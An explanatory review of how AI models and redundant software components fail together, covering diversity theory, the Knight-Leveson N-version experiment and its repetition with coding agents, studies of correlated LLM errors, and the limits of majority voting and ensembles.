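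Such sharing breaks both models' assumption that each component is a separate draw. Two teams that fine-tune the same base model start from the same draw. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures*, consider completely isolated development unlikely in practice, because developers often have the same education and use the same reference books, and a correction to the specification reaches every team. They therefore extended the theory to cover these common influences.

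A single input is enough to show the effect. Suppose a training set has a 10 per cent chance of containing no fallen ladders. A model misses a fallen ladder 90 per cent of the time if its training set had none, and 1 per cent of the time if it had some.

| Training data for the two models | Each model misses the ladder | Both miss it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate sets, each with a 10% chance of the gap | 9.9% | 1.0% |
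| One shared set with a 10% chance of the gap | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| One larger shared set with a 1% chance of the gap | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Sharing the data makes double misses eight times as common without changing either model's miss rate. But if the teams pool their data and this makes the gap ten times less likely, double misses are rarer than with separate sets, even though the two models' failures are more closely linked.

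Salako and Strigini describe the same trade-off for communication between teams. Correcting a mistake in the specification removes a likely cause of shared failures but may also spread one team's view of the problem to the others. Aircraft makers have weighed this trade-off differently. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, while Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. Testing involves a similar trade-off. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. If two teams fix whatever errors the same benchmark reveals, the remaining errors are more likely to be ones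 that the benchmark misses in both models.

### Algorithmic monoculture

The same reasoning applies to components that nobody designed as a redundant system. A person who applies to ten employers needs only one of them to recognise a good application, so the ten hiring systems are redundant for that person. If all ten employers use the same screening model, a single error can lead to ten rejections. Researchers call this widespread reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

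*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without a sudden breakdown. In its model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each ranks them using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that both firms share. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but if both firms use it, their hires can be worse overall than if both had used their evaluators, because both firms' rankings contain the same mistakes. Each firm may still do better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to give it up.

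In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) divided the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For the two camera models above, this ratio would be 8.3. They hypothesized that systems which share training data or base models produce more uniform outcomes. Applicants whom all the systems tend to fail have a high θ in Eckhardt and Lee's terms, and sending out more applications helps them much less than it helps others.

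The argument for diversity is weaker when the shared component is much better than the alternatives. In the ladder example, pooling the data reduced the number of cases both models missed, even though it linked the models more closely. Some uniform decisions may also be correct, as when ten employers reject an applicant who lacks a required licence.

### One particular pair

Both models average over all the components that a process could have produced, but an operator has one particular pair. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with an invented process that can produce four different programs, each of which fails on certain inputs. A program drawn from this process fails on 58 of 10,000 inputs on average, and two programs drawn independently fail together on 37. Working through the possible pairs shows how little this average says about any one of them:

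| Inputs on which both programs fail, in 10,000 | Probability of drawing such a pair |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 42% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 45 | 12% |
| 55 | 1% |
| 85 | 36% |

No pair fails together on 37 inputs. The most likely outcome is a pair that never fails together, but in more than a third of the draws the two programs fail on exactly the same inputs, so the second adds nothing. We also can't infer much from a single pair about the process that produced it. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two programs that never fail on the same input do better than independent failures would predict, yet they could come from a process whose programs fail independently on average, just as a fair coin can land heads twice in a row.

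A version of the formula does hold for a particular pair. Let ωA(x) be 1 if component A fails on input x and 0 if it doesn't, and define ωB(x) in the same way. Then:

P(both fail) = P(A fails)·P(B fails) + Cov(ωA, ωB)

This covariance can be positive or negative whatever the development process was. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers cannot assume a level of dependence and have to measure it on the components they have built. The result also depends on the mix of inputs. If half of all obstacles appeared at night instead of a tenth, the two camera models would both miss about 41 in 10,000 instead of 8.3. This would be only twice the rate expected if they failed independently, because each model alone would miss 4.6 per cent.

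A second component can also be worth adding because a particular component may be much worse than average. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a second program only halves the average failure probability, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but reduces the failure probability that a developer could promise with 99 per cent confidence from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. This would happen if the better programs all shared the same few faults, while the extra faults in the worse programs caused failures on different inputs. The second program would then mainly protect against an unusually bad first one.

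## How often do today's models fail together?

Researchers test whether components fail independently by running them on the same inputs, recording which inputs each one gets wrong, and comparing the overlap with what chance alone would produce. Most of the evidence comes from computer programs and multiple-choice questions, where testing is easy and the correct output is usually clear.

### Measures of failing together

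The simplest measure is K, the number of inputs on which at least two components fail. Its counterpart μ is the number expected if the components failed independently. With T inputs:

μ = T × (1 - P(no component fails) - P(exactly one fails))

Both probabilities follow from the components' individual failure rates. In the running example, μ is 10 for 100,000 obstacles, and K is about 200 under the dependence in the opening table.

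Even with independent failures, K would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about √μ when failures are rare. The z-statistic, (K - μ)/√μ, measures the strength of the evidence against independence as the number of standard deviations by which K exceeds its expected value. Here z is 60, whereas independent failures would put it outside ±2.6 in only about one experiment in a hundred. But z also grows with the number of tests, so with a million obstacles and the same dependence it would be 190. The ratio K/μ, which measures how much more often the components fail together than they would if independent, would stay at 20.

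The φ correlation is the correlation between two components' failure records, such as the 0.19 calculated earlier for the running example. It equals 1 only if both components fail on exactly the same inputs, and it is undefined if either component never fails.

How often two question-answering models agree mostly reflects how accurate they are. Two models that each answer 95 per cent of questions correctly agree on at least 90 per cent, even if they never make the same mistake. Researchers therefore often consider only the questions both models get wrong, and count how often the two choose the same wrong answer. If there are three wrong options and the models pick among them at random, they agree a third of the time.

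That baseline can be far too low. Suppose one wrong option is so plausible that 80 per cent of mistaken models choose it, while 10 per cent choose each of the other two. Two mistaken models that choose independently would then agree 66 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). The measure also doesn't show how often both models are wrong.

Redundancy effectiveness measures how much dependence between failures reduces the benefit of redundancy. It is the gain in reliability from a redundant arrangement, divided by the gain if its components failed independently. In the running example, a single model misses 100 of 10,000 obstacles. An independent pair would miss 1, a gain of 99. The dependent pair misses 20, a gain of 80, so its effectiveness is 80/99, or 0.81, even though its models fail together 20 times as often as independent models would.

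### The 1986 experiment

In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of the same program. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simplified missile defence system, without discussing it with one another. The program checked radar points against 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

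Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that recalculates the results, estimates that there would have been 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. The observed number, K, was therefore about ten times the expected number, μ, and z was 100.5.

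K counts an input once no matter how many programs fail on it, so it understates the clustering. Three or more programs failed on 704 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of inputs with three or more failures would be less than one in the million. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would be expected to share about 0.3 failures.

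Some students had made the same mistake. Two of them checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in the other, and all 37 were among the 231. Counting only these failures, φ is 0.40, which sounds moderate even though the second program never failed alone. Programs with the same mistake could also fail on mostly different inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which rounding makes unreliable in borderline cases. This made their programs fail between 71 and 206 times each, but more than one of them failed on the same input only eight times.

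Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misstated its methods and results. The original paper answered the possible objection that the programmers were students by noting that the most experienced real-time programmer among them had written a program with several shared faults. Better working conditions may still help, since Almeida and colleagues report that a later experiment by Cai and colleagues found far fewer coincident failures when programmers had better training and a stable specification.

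Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for this one problem. They wrote that N-version programming might still work but could be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts.

### The same test with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The researchers ran 23 language models in five coding tools and asked each model to write the program from the 1986 specification three times, once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. These programs were then tested on a million inputs, and 27 of them never failed. On 429 of the inputs, two or more programs failed together, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29).

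Most of the coincident failures came from one geometry problem. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ greatly in size when the points are almost in a line. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

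This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' tools. In each language, at least two programs failed on 419 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. Shape of Code obtained slightly different counts but reached the same conclusion. A few other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which allows two ways of measuring an angle. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results after rounding, and any result that differed from the reference program's counted as a failure.

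The overall ratio of 429 to 115, about 3.7, is much lower than the ratios within each language, which range from 17 to 155, because one program failed 10,469 times. Failures that frequent will coincide with those of other programs even by chance, and this program accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without it, μ would be about 30 and K at least 419, a ratio of about 14.

The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote within each.

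| Failures in a million inputs | Single programs | Majority of three |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share that never fail | 56% | 68% |
| Mean | 387 | 131 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| 99th percentile | 6,004 | 419 |
| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

The mean fell by two thirds, but the worst of the 48 programs accounted for 56 per cent of the original mean. Its 10,469 failures contributed 218 of the 387, and the other 47 programs averaged 173 failures. Voting removes nearly all the failures that only one program makes, because the two programs grouped with it outvote it.

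Voting reduced failures from the shared mistake much less. If 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, 5,406 of the 17,296 groups would contain at least two of the 18 and fail on all 419. The mean would then be 5,406 × 419/17,296 = 131, which matches the published mean. The mistake would affect 37.5 per cent of single programs and 31 per cent of groups. That is why voting hardly changed the 95th percentile, the number of failures that 95 per cent of programs or groups do not exceed.

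If the researchers had thrown out the worst program first, voting would have lowered the mean only from 173 to between 123 and 136, depending on whether that program was one of the 18.

### Larger samples of programs

Both experiments used one specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 224 programming-contest problems and asked for solutions in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded the 41 per cent of programs that failed a basic check and compared the rest in pairs, using a score similar to a z-score, in which 0 means independence.

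The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests. Two programs that each fail 5 of 20 tests would share an average of 1.25 failures by chance, and sharing 3 would give a score of about 2. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, the average score rose to 3.39. The score is calculated as if all tests were equally hard, so part of it reflects the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

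Majority voting raised reliability from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. A group counted as reliable on a problem only if its majority passed every test. The redundancy effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, so larger groups did not capture a noticeably larger share of the possible gain. What the programs had in common mattered more:

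| Composition of the group | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Asking one model for a "creative" solution does little, while using a second model helps considerably. The choice of models matters. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least correlated failures, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. With one pair of weak models, voting among five programs was worse than using a single one. No combination was more reliable than the best model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone and 0.97 when combined with GPT-4.1-mini.

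Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs and found that programs with different failure records could have the same fault. On one problem about the layout of values on a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Tests that happened to include few layouts that expose this mistake would have made the programs look more independent than they were.

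Almeida and colleagues measured the benefit of a second program differently. They divided the average failure rate of single programs by that of a pair, which fails only if both programs fail. If two programs fail independently, each on 1 in 10,000 inputs, this ratio is 10,000. They also removed the least reliable programs step by step to see how the ratio changes as programs improve.

| Task and average failure rate of a single program | Two human-written programs | Two model-written programs | One of each | Independent failures |
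|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "3n+1", 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,344 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| "Factovisors", 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairing a human-written program with a model-written one worked best in both tasks, but the mixed pairs achieved 63 per cent of the ratio expected from independent failures in 3n+1 and only 0.4 per cent in Factovisors. Human and model errors differed unusually clearly in 3n+1, because commercial models rarely made the common human mistake about the order of the two numbers. On a third task, human-written pairs did better than model-written ones, with a ratio of 2,093 compared with 1,206 at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

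Such ratios should be interpreted carefully at very low failure rates, because few faulty programs remain and one fault can dominate the result. Pairing a human-written program with one from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, gave a ratio of 2.9 million on the 3n+1 problem. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive because the human-written program supplied almost all of the pair's reliability.

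### Models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied answers instead of programs. They used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared their ratings with human ones.

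On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

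A regression separated the effects of several characteristics. For the résumés, the outcome is the correlation between two models' deviations from the human ratings.

| | 349 models | 71 models | 20 models, résumés |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Same developer | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +0.08 | no data | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.09 |

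On the 71-model leaderboard, models' accuracy affected their agreement far more than who developed them. Choosing models from two different companies would hardly have reduced agreement, while choosing two of the more accurate models would have raised it to about 74 per cent.

These figures don't prove that the models share a cause of error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may choose the same wrong answer because it is closer to the truth than the other wrong answers. Mistakes in the answer key can also make models appear to fail together. If 3 per cent of the official answers were wrong, two perfect models would both score 97 per cent and agree on every answer marked wrong.

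The reason models make the same errors may not matter to the people affected. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a different model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. With independent random rankings, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. Some of them may have been poor candidates for every job, so the gap may overstate the harm from shared errors.

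### Evidence from newer models

Several papers from 2026 test newer models, and some use better baselines. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for some wrong options being more tempting than others. They ran 38 models five times on every question of ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two mistaken models would choose the same option on a given question. They then calculated how far the pair's agreement exceeded that estimate, on a scale where 0 means no excess and 1 means the maximum.

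The excess was typically about 0.14, modest but not negligible. Suppose two models each get 20 per cent of questions wrong and, when both are wrong, choose the same wrong option half the time. If their errors were independent, they would give the same wrong answer on 5.6 per cent of the questions that at least one gets wrong. An excess of 0.14 raises this to 19 per cent.

Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together without testing them on questions with known answers. They compressed the models' replies to unrelated open-ended prompts. If two sets of replies compress much better together than separately, they have patterns in common. The excess averaged 0.17 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.09 among those with the least similar. Similarity in meaning alone predicted almost nothing.

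A large group of models can all fail on the same problem even when the average for pairs is low. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A system that chooses one of the models' answers could therefore be right on at most 94.8 per cent of these problems. A calculation based on the correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2 per cent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 per cent. An error in the answer key would also count as a failure of every model.

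Among 15 of these models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.46 between models from different developers and 0.53 between models from the same developer on a mix of mostly easy questions. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.38 and 0.40. Like Kim and colleagues' regression, these results suggest that using models from different developers makes their errors only slightly more independent.

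In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Mistaken models can therefore agree very often even when another model answers correctly. A majority vote did not always select the correct answer. It was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

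Numerical errors can be strongly correlated too. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from previous research, so the comparison is rough. By the earlier formula for averages, combining three equally accurate forecasters reduces the standard deviation of the error by about 8 per cent at ρ = 0.77, but by 32 per cent at ρ = 0.2.

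Other results give reason for caution about the multiple-choice evidence. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question, and it depended largely on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Small samples are another problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. In one comparison, with only 12 shared wrong answers, the excess over chance was not statistically significant.

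### Do better models fail more alike?

Kim and colleagues concluded that models may be converging in their errors as they improve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also suggests this. It had language models judge which of two answers was better, and found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. The pattern was weaker on a second data set, where the leading models were hardly more accurate than the others.

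Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programs, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways and weaker ones tended to fail together. In the high-overlap problems they studied, 254 programs shared a fault that made them run out of time on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none. This may explain the difference, since overlap can fall as models stop making such simple mistakes.

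The difference may lie in the tasks. A multiple-choice question offers only a few ways to be wrong, far fewer than a program does, and once the easy errors are gone, the remaining multiple-choice errors may be concentrated on misleading options and wrong answer keys. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest leading models, so the strongest models they tested may not represent the most capable ones. The existing evidence doesn't settle whether the next generation of models will fail together more or less often.

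### Dependent, but still useful

The experiments show that failures can't generally be assumed to be independent, but most of them also show that redundancy helps. In Almeida and colleagues' second task, a single program failed once in 100,000 inputs, while a mixed pair failed about once in 41 million. The pair therefore failed 407 times less often than a single program, but about 250 times more often than the once in 10 billion that independence would predict. An engineer would have good reason to add the second program, but a regulator who had accepted the independence figure would have approved a far less reliable system than the one described.

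Beating the average component is also a weak test of a group. In the repetition of the 1986 experiment, all 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex tool handled the million inputs without a failure, so using any one of them would have been better than taking the vote of a randomly formed group. Nogueira and colleagues recommend testing the strongest single model before building a group.

Voting is better when a developer can't tell which component is best. All 48 programs had passed 200 acceptance tests. A program that fails on 10,469 of a million inputs still passes 200 random tests about one time in eight, and a program that fails on only the 419 shared inputs passes more than nine times in ten. A vote would usually have protected a developer who had unknowingly picked the worst program. But if a second program in the group also had the circle mistake, the vote would still have been wrong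 on all 419 shared inputs.

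## When does voting or cross-checking remove errors?

A majority vote corrects a model's error only if most of the other voters don't make the same one. The standard result on voting comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785 for juries whose members err independently. If each of N voters (N odd) is right with probability p on a yes-or-no question, then:

P(majority right) = sum of C(N, k)·pᵏ·(1 - p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ over all k > N/2

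Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of N. If three models are each wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, exactly two of them are wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7 per cent, and all three on 0.1 per cent, so the majority is wrong on 2.8 per cent. The error keeps shrinking as voters are added. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give it an upper limit of exp(-2N(p - ½)²), which falls exponentially with N. The theorem also implies that voting increases the error when each model is wrong more than half the time. If three models are each wrong 60 per cent of the time, their majority is wrong 65 per cent of the time.

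Now suppose each model still has a 10 per cent error rate, but half of its errors come from a fixed 5 per cent of inputs on which all the models fail. On the other inputs, they fail independently.

| Number of models | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 5% of inputs defeat every model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

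Voting removes nearly all the errors that components make independently, but none of the errors they share. The vehicle in the running example could add an equally reliable radar model and brake whenever at least two of the three models detect something. It would then miss about 3 obstacles in 10,000 if the models' errors were independent, but it would still miss every obstacle that spray hid from all three sensors.

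### The effective number of votes

A common way to express the loss is the effective number of votes, the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much as that of the N correlated ones:

N_eff = N/(1 + (N - 1)ρ)

For votes, ρ is the correlation between two models' failure records. In the example with shared failures, ρ is 0.47, so three models count as 1.5 independent ones, eleven count as 1.9, and adding more can never raise the count above 1/ρ = 2.1. The same limit applies to averages of numerical estimates.

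The effective number is only a rough guide to how often a vote goes wrong, because pairwise correlation doesn't determine how the failures of three or more models overlap. With three models at 10 per cent error and ρ = 0.47, each pair fails together on 5.3 per cent of inputs. If every pair fails together on the same inputs, the majority is wrong on 5.3 per cent. If the pairs' shared failures overlap as little as possible, the majority is wrong on 14.7 per cent, which is worse than using one model.

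### An error floor

To say how well a very large group can do, you need a model of the whole pattern of failures. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use one based on the bell curve. On each input, every model has a hidden score:

Z = √ρ·U + √(1 - ρ)·ξ

U is shared by all models and is low when an input is hard for all of them, while ξ is separate for each model. Both follow a standard bell curve. A model fails when its score falls below the threshold Φ⁻¹(ε), where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Each model therefore fails on a share ε of inputs.

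With an unlimited number of models, the separate parts balance out around √ρ·U. More than half of the models then fail whenever √ρ·U is below the threshold, and the probability of that is the error floor:

error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

| Correlation of hidden scores | Floor if each model errs on 10% | Floor if each model errs on 30% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 7.6% | 28% |

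Turkmen and colleagues proved that no other way of combining the answers can beat this floor if all the models have the same error rate and every pair has the same correlation. To get below it, a developer needs more accurate or less correlated models.

In this formula, ρ is the correlation of the hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation of the failures. At a 10 per cent error rate, hidden scores with a correlation of 0.5 produce failures with a correlation of about 0.25. Putting 0.25 into the formula would give a floor of 0.5 per cent instead of 3.5 per cent.

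Turkmen and colleagues fitted the model to 12 language models answering medical questions and found an average correlation of 0.55 between hidden scores. The fit used only pairs of language models, but it reproduced fairly well how often three or more failed at once. It may be less accurate elsewhere, since pairwise correlations greatly understated how often all 67 language models in Chen's test failed together.

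### When wrong answers scatter

On a yes-or-no question, any two models that are wrong give the same answer. With more possible answers, models that fail on the same input can give different wrong answers, which may keep them from outvoting the right answer, or at least from agreeing on a wrong one.

Voting can catch errors even when models' failures are perfectly correlated, as long as their wrong answers differ. Suppose three models all fail on the same question and each picks a wrong answer at random. If the question is multiple choice with three wrong options, at least two models pick the same one 78 per cent of the time. If the answer is a number and there are 100 equally likely wrong ones, this happens only 3 per cent of the time. In the other 97 per cent, all three answers differ, so the system can report that there is no majority instead of giving a wrong answer.

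The right answer can also win with less than half of the votes. If 40 per cent of a model's answers to a question are right and the rest divide evenly among six wrong ones, the right answer leads by 40 to 10, and a vote over enough answers will nearly always select it. If instead 50 per cent of the answers are the same wrong one, adding more votes makes that error more likely to win.

Fortuna and Bertalanič state this generally for repeated samples from one model. As the number of samples grows, the majority vote converges on the model's most common answer to each question, right or wrong. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in groups of up to 30 copies of the same model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy was right on 34.3 per cent of the problems, and at least one of 30 copies was right on 54.4 per cent. Voting among copies that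 answered directly barely improved accuracy, and the results matched the theory's predictions to within half a percentage point on average. The scores were low partly because most of the models had to answer before explaining their reasoning.

For questions with only two outcomes, they also proved a limit on what an unlimited number of votes can change:

change in accuracy ≤ 2p(1 - p)(1 - ρ)

Here p is the model's average accuracy. The copies don't influence one another, so ρ comes entirely from some questions being harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. At 90 per cent accuracy and ρ = 0.9, voting can raise or lower accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points. Averaging also helped little on puzzles that ask for a rough order of magnitude. About 87 per cent of the squared error was common to all of a model's samples, and averaging them reduced the error by about 6 per cent.

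### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* shows that a vote can do worse than the best single model when different models choose the same wrong answer. On its 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, the vote of all 15 models was right on about 257 (84.3 per cent), while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 276 (90.5 per cent). The vote therefore overturned Gemini's right answers on about 19 more questions than it corrected Gemini's wrong ones.

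The researchers say the vote did worse than Gemini because the models' errors were correlated. Some of the 15 models were weak, with Command R the lowest at 57.7 per cent, and each model had one vote. But if their errors had been independent, at least eight of the 15 would still have been right on about 98 per cent of the questions, so weak models alone can't explain the result. When errors are correlated, though, weak models may well make the result worse by adding votes for the popular wrong option. A vote among only the three or five strongest models would show how much the weak ones lowered the vote's accuracy.

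The vote still did far better than the average model, which was right on 74.6 per cent, and it beat 11 of the 15.

At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but this does not support the researchers' conclusion that the models collectively "know" the answer. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much correct knowledge a better method of combining the answers could recover.

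Some of the shared failures also came from the questions themselves. All 15 models missed the same five questions. Two had "both" or "none" as the correct answer, one required a document the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a point that legal scholars dispute.

### Comparing the reasoning instead of counting votes

If a minority has the right answer, a system can recover it only by using something other than the vote count. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) split each model's written reasoning into steps and merged matching steps to form a tree. Wherever the tree branched, an "auditor" model read what the branches had in common and the next few steps of each, then chose the better-supported branch. They trained the auditor on cases that included wrong majorities, so that it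 would not simply follow the larger group.

Voting scores zero, by definition, on questions where the majority was wrong but at least one model was right. The auditor chose the right answer on 65 per cent of these questions in GSM8K and 82 per cent in AMC, a set of competition problems. Most questions aren't of this kind, so its advantage over voting across all questions in four benchmarks was about 3.2 percentage points. A model that judged the complete answers did about as well as voting, so the auditor's gain seems to come from looking at the exact point of disagreement, from its special training, or from both. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

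### A million steps without an error

The best-known success of voting comes from a task with a long chain of steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ - 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier test, leading language models had reliably solved the puzzle only with up to five or six disks.

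Meyerson and colleagues called a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, separately for each move. Each call contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position. It saw no other earlier text, so it couldn't copy old mistakes as the models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment did. But an accepted error would still have made the position wrong for every later move.

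For each move, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and that there is only one competing wrong answer. For every sequence of votes that puts the wrong answer k ahead, swapping right and wrong gives a sequence that puts the right answer k ahead, and this second sequence is (p/(1 - p))ᵏ times as likely. So:

P(right answer wins) = 1/(1 + ((1 - p)/p)ᵏ)

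At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per call, a run without voting would contain about 1,000 errors. The chance of an error-free run is about 35 per cent with k = 2 and 99.9 per cent with k = 3.

The cost follows from the same race. Each vote moves the right answer's lead up by one with probability p and down by one otherwise, an average gain of 2p - 1, so a lead of k takes about k/(2p - 1) votes. If one call costs c, the task has s steps, and the system keeps a share v of the responses, then:

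total cost ≈ c·s·k/(v(2p - 1))

The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of s. The table gives the values for a 95 per cent chance of completing the million steps without an error, if the system keeps every response.

| Error rate per call | Required lead k | Average votes per step |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |

Voting works better when each call produces few moves, because votes are added together only if the answers match completely. When one call has to produce many moves, correct answers still match each other, but wrong ones rarely match anything, and most calls are wasted. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that, at a 1 per cent error rate per move, asking for 100 moves per call roughly doubles the cost, and asking for 1,000 multiplies it by about 17,000.

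The system used k = 3 and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The error rate rose to about 10 per cent in responses longer than roughly 700 tokens, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. Such responses were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. Discarding them mainly reduced double errors, the steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, no more than one or two double errors would be expected in the whole run. Many more occurred when the length limit was generous and a program repaired badly formatted answers, and discarding the suspect responses removed some of them.

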